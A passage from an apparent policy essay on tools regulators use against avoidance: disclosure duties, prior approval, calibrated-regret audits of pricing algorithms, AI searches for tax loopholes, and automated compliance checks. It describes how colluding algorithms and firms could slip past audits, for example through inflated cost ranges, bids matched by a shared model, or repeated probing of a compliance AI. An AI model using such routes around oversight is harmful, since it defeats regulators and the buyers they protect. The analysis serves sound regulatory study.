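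The uncertainty costs honest companies money. Suppose a lawful reorganisation carries a 10 percent risk of a challenge that would cost $2 million to fight. The company will abandon the plan if it is worth less than $200,000, even though it would win. Court outcomes are also hard to predict. The Canadian government won four of the six cases on its rule that reached the Supreme Court between 2005 and 2023, one of them by a single vote. The IRS was cautious with its own doctrine, requiring its large-business examiners to get a senior executive's approval to invoke it from 2011 to 2022.

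Schneier (2021) raises a more basic objection in *The Coming AI Hackers*, that systems held together by flexible norms are easier to exploit than those with rigid rules because they leave more room for interpretation. This is right if the company's own reading prevails, as it does when nobody challenges it. But if a court has the last word, vagueness works against the company, because the company can't test its reading in private.

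### Duties to disclose

A company can avoid a court's judgement by hiding an arrangement. A duty to disclose the arrangement makes failing to report it a violation too. This violation is easier to prove than the scheme itself, because the agency only has to show that the company took part and didn't file the required form.

In the United States, taxpayers must report any transaction that is the same as, or substantially similar to, one on the IRS's list of abusive transactions, the source of most of the schemes in Shelter Check. They must also report some unlisted transactions with suspicious features, such as an adviser who insists on secrecy or promises to refund the fee if the scheme fails. Advisers must report too, and keep lists of their clients. If an adviser sells one scheme to fifty clients and each has an independent 5 percent chance of disclosing it, there is a 92 percent chance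 that at least one does, and the IRS can then use the client list to find the others.

The IRS also gets more time to find listed transactions that taxpayers don't disclose. It normally has three years to examine a return, but for these transactions the time doesn't run out until a year after somebody discloses them. If the IRS had a 5 percent chance of detecting such a scheme each year, it would catch 14 percent of them in three years and 64 percent in twenty.

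Much work can remain after disclosure: the IRS knew about abusive conservation easement deals for years, and stopping them still took litigation and a new statute. An owner who gives up the right to develop a piece of land can deduct the value of that right. Promoters sold shares in partnerships that owned cheap land, and the partnerships then claimed deductions based on inflated valuations. In December 2016 the IRS listed deals that offered investors deductions of at least two and a half times what they had paid, but promoters kept selling them. In 2022 the US Tax Court set the listing aside because the IRS had not first asked for public comments, and Congress limited the deductions a few weeks later. The IRS listed the deals again, with the proper procedure, in 2024.

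Promoters can redesign a scheme to stay under the threshold, for example by offering 2.4 times the investment. The penalty for failing to disclose a listed transaction is also capped at $200,000 for a company, which is 2 percent of a $10 million saving, though other penalties rise if an undisclosed scheme fails. A wider duty to disclose catches more schemes but also brings in more lawful filings that someone has to read. The IRS had already identified the 345 partnerships with unexplained balance sheets that it never examined.

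### Approval before the act

Under prior approval, a company may not act until it has shown that the act is safe, so nothing gets through if the agency runs out of time. The United States regulates medicines this way. From 1938 manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 Congress also required evidence that it worked. The government then reviewed the drugs approved in between, which companies had sold without having to show that they worked. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

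The applicant now does the searching, but may search for evidence that merely looks good. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of appearing effective in one trial, a company that runs twenty trials has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one favorable result to submit. US developers must file their plans before they test a new drug on people, so the regulator knows how many trials there were. An agency that approves corporate arrangements needs a similar record of rejected applications, or a company with a good AI can submit versions of the divided plant until one passes.

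Reviewers also refuse honest applicants, and if abusive plans are rare, even careful reviewers may refuse more lawful plans than abusive ones, just as most of a detector's flags can fall on lawful filings. When reviewers delay a good drug, patients can die without it. The patients affected usually never learn what they missed, while a harmful drug that reviewers approved becomes widely known, so an agency has a reason to refuse too often.

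Requiring approval works for acts that are worth little without official recognition, such as selling a medicine openly or holding a separate permit for each half-plant. A company that secretly releases solvent at night won't apply for approval. But an agency can still use applications as leverage. For example, regulators withheld approval of Volkswagen's next diesel models until the company explained its emissions.

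### Proving good conduct instead of hunting for bad

An agency can also ask a company to prove that it meets a narrower condition, one that is easy to check and sufficient for compliance. Nobody then has to list the ways of breaking the rule. For example, a bank could prove that it assigned loans to its products by public lottery, so buyers would not have to attempt the intractable search for a planted group of bad loans.

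*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) develops such a test for sellers whose algorithms set prices. Learning algorithms can arrive at high prices without communicating, which is not illegal in the United States under current doctrine. Reading their code may reveal little, and running them on simulated markets may miss the inputs on which they collude, just as emissions tests missed the conditions in which Volkswagen's software cheated. The paper proposes that a seller is not colluding if her prices are roughly the best she can set given market conditions, including her rivals' prices.

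In one example, two sellers have costs of $10 and $20, on a scale where the most any buyer would pay is $100. When they compete, they charge about $50 and $55. When they collude, they charge $60 and $66, and the first seller's profit per visiting buyer rises from about $16 to $17.11. But she could make $17.73 by charging $52 while her rival stays at $66. The test looks for this shortfall of 62 cents per buyer, which she gives up by continuing to collude.

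To measure what Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret, the auditor takes each price the seller used and calculates how much more she would have made by always charging some other price in its place. The weaker "best-in-hindsight" test compares her profit only with what she would have made by charging one fixed price throughout, and it can miss collusion. Suppose one seller can recognise buyers who won't pay more than $50. She charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same as her rival. No single price would have earned her more, so she passes the weaker test. She fails the calibrated one because she would have earned more by charging $60 whenever she charged $66.

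Researchers disagree about whether the weaker test would be good enough. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) includes it as a possible basis for regulation. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market in which neither seller has private information, both pass the weaker test, and both still charge too much for a constant fraction of the time. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that algorithms of the weaker type can sustain arbitrarily high prices, although the two such algorithms simulated in the paper settled on competitive prices.

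### What the audit needs

To pass the audit, a seller has to log, for each round, the probability with which her algorithm chose each price, the price it posted and how much she sold. She also has to try every price now and then, because the auditor can't otherwise know what would have happened at prices she didn't choose. If her algorithm posts $52 with a probability of 2 percent and makes one sale at that price, the auditor counts that sale as fifty to make up for the rounds in which the algorithm posted another price.

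Hartline and colleagues show that the following number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p / ε)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest price, ε is the margin of error, π is the lowest probability with which the seller posts any price, and α is the accepted chance of a wrong result. The table uses a highest price of $100 and 95 percent confidence.

| Possible prices | Lowest probability of any price | Margin of error | Rounds that are enough |
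|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | $5 | 61 million |
| 10 | 1% | $5 | 6.8 billion |
| 10 | 1% | $1 | 170 billion |
| 10 | 1% | 30 cents | 1.9 trillion |

A website with a million visits a day would reach the first figure in two months and the last in about 5,000 years. A $5 margin is far too coarse to detect a seller who passes up 62 cents. The formula gives an amount that is always enough, so real audits may need less. Still, Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that the method suits online markets with very frequent sales. Testing more prices more often reduces the number of rounds but costs the seller money.

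Some honest sellers will fail the audit. In the first version, a competitive seller who never tries certain prices can't pass, even if she avoids them only because she prefers $2.99 to $3.00. The refined version lets her leave prices out, but the auditor then assumes the highest regret consistent with her records. If one buyer in ten bought at $50, the auditor assumes that up to one in ten would have bought at $55. A seller who has never tried a lower price fares worse, since the auditor may have to assume that everyone would have bought at it. Hartline and colleagues think the seller is responsible for supplying the missing evidence. They also accept that sellers with poor algorithms will fail, because they consider good ones readily available.

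### What the audit misses

The auditor usually knows only a range for the seller's costs and accepts any cost in that range that makes her prices look sensible. In the example, $60 would be the first seller's best price if her cost were about $26 instead of $10, so an auditor who allows costs of up to $30 would pass her. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations of sellers whose algorithms had learned to charge too much. The sellers' regret was high when the auditor used a narrow, accurate cost range, but low when the range extended far above their true costs. The auditor therefore has to investigate costs as well, which brings back part of the ordinary search. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led her to lower her prices.

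A second gap comes from examining sellers one at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. If two bidders each bid a random amount between $0 and $100, the higher bid averages $67 when they choose independently and $50 when they always bid the same. The auctioneer loses a quarter of the revenue, yet each bidder's record looks exactly as it would in honest competition. Bidders who run the same AI model might match each other a little without any agreement. Among twenty language models, Xu and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.053 between the unexplained parts of two bids when both came from the same model, and almost zero when the models differed.

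They argue that calibrated regret doesn't expose this conduct either, because honest bids vary for reasons an auditor can't explain, and a test lenient enough to pass honest bidders also passes matched bidders. This result depends on how noisy honest bids are, and they have checked part of it only in simulations. The correlation they measured is also small.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, a preliminary draft by Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), describes a way to look for breaches. An auditor queries a frozen copy of a pricing algorithm, maps how it would respond to its rival's prices, and looks for patterns of reward and punishment. Such patterns correlated strongly with excess profits in the simple learning algorithms tested. The auditor needs less market data but has to know that the frozen copy matches the algorithm the seller runs.

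A mathematical proof has a similar limit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang describe a possible rule under which sellers must prove that their code meets a formal specification. A computer can check such a proof quickly, however hard it was to find, which favours the regulator. But a person still has to judge whether the specification captures what the law means by collusion, and check that the server is running the same code that was proved to comply. If the specification omits matched bidding, a seller who does it can still supply a valid proof.

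### Testing a rule before it takes effect

Lawmakers could also search for loopholes before anyone can use them. Schneier's 2021 essay, an early statement of the idea behind this, compares the tax code to software, with bugs that can become vulnerabilities, and describes tax lawyers and accountants as the researchers who look for them. Cybersecurity Dive (2021) reports that Schneier told a security conference that a software company could use AI to find and fix every automatically discoverable flaw before releasing a product. A legislature could do the same with a bill, and SocioHack's rediscovery of past reforms suggests that AI would find some of the loopholes.

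Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, built a prototype around the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a well-known scheme that multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to move profits through Ireland and the Netherlands to tax havens. They translated parts of about a dozen legal sources into formal rules that a computer can apply. The model covers the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland, with Bermuda as a tax haven.

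A simulated American company starts with a patent and can create a subsidiary, license the patent or transfer it. Sales in each country are fixed, from $700 million in the United States to $30 million in Ireland. The program tries many sequences of these actions, calculates the tax on each, and increasingly favours the more profitable ones. Profits after tax fell into distinct groups, even though every plan that sells in all four countries has the same sales. Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups.

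Fratrič and colleagues then had a second program learn what the most profitable plans had in common. It found the core of the scheme, in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the others. But the researchers had not classed about one in six of the plans that matched the learned rule as avoidance, so a law banning every match would also affect lawful businesses. The researchers leave changes in the law to people.

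Fratrič and colleagues searched for a famous scheme among rules they had selected because they were relevant to it, so the prototype doesn't show that the method would find an unknown scheme in the whole tax code. The main bottleneck was translating legal text into formal rules, which even the larger language models they tried did not do reliably enough. If the translation is wrong, the program may find loopholes that don't exist or miss real ones.

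Testing a statute for loopholes once, before enactment, also isn't enough. An agency can search old records with better AI each year, but a statute's wording stays the same while companies search it with better AI. Suppose a draft has 100 loopholes and the legislature closes 90 before enactment. If companies' searches are independent of the legislature's and initially find half of the original 100, companies can expect to know 5 of the 10 still open. When better AI lets them find 90 of the 100, they can expect to know 9. The legislature can repeat its own search, but it also has to act on the results. Schneier gives the example of a 2017 US tax law that accidentally left some bereaved military families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everyone acknowledged the mistake, but Congress took until December 2019 to repeal the change.

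### Compliance tools as evidence

A regulator might accept a check by a company's own AI as evidence that the company complied with the law. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose this, mainly for laws on AI, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI. A firm that properly runs an approved compliance system might face fewer inspections, or be presumed to have complied unless the agency proves otherwise. A statute could also treat proper use as conclusive evidence of reasonable care, which would block negligence suits. Firms that mislead or manipulate the system would not get this protection.

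They also propose "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until a tool can do most of the compliance work. In one example, the tool must be able to decide whether the law covers an AI model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent, for no more than $10,000. This protects small firms from high costs, but the rule will come too late if the danger arises before the tool exists.

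When approved firms are inspected less often, the tool has to provide part of the deterrence. If the fine is four times the gain, deterring a violation takes a 20 percent chance of detection. If inspections give approved firms only a 5 percent chance of being caught, the tool or someone watching it has to expose a cheating firm nearly 16 percent of the time. The tool can't do that if the firm gives it false pump logs, unless it also receives data the firm doesn't control.

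A firm can also privately test versions of a violation on the tool until one passes, as a company could with an AI that reviews tax schemes. Other firms with the same tool can then use that version. O'Keefe and Frazier want several competing suppliers, mainly to keep prices down. Differences between the suppliers' tools would also limit how far a single mistake spreads.

They also suggest that a firm's AI could ask a government AI for guidance and get an almost immediate answer. That would reduce the uncertainty that broad standards create for honest companies, but dishonest ones could use it to find the limits of the rule. The agency could discourage this by keeping a firm's questions and searching them for repeated variations on one scheme. But O'Keefe and Frazier would keep confidential business information from human officials unless it mattered in a later dispute, which would make honest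 firms more willing to ask. An AI system could look for these patterns without showing officials the details, though someone would have to decide when it may alert them.

### Actors who help write the rules

All of these devices depend on lawmakers wanting the rule to work. Schneier points out that lobbyists put some tax loopholes into the law deliberately, and that legislators don't always notice. Testing the bill would reveal such a provision to an opponent who didn't know about it, but it wouldn't stop a majority that wanted it. Publishing the test results before the vote would at least make it harder for legislators to claim that nobody knew.

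An actor can also change the test instead of beating it. The seller who charges $60 doesn't need to fool the auditor if she can persuade the regulator that costs in her industry are $26. A supplier of compliance tools may lobby for the standard that its own tool meets most easily.

Broad powers are most dangerous if officials use them to take control of the government. An anti-avoidance standard lets a captured court rule against opponents who have followed the wording of the law, and prior approval lets a captured agency keep them from acting at all. Precise rules give such officials less discretion, although they leave ordinary companies more loopholes. Lawmakers can limit the danger by having one body write a standard, another apply it and an independent court review the result, as long as no single office appoints all three.
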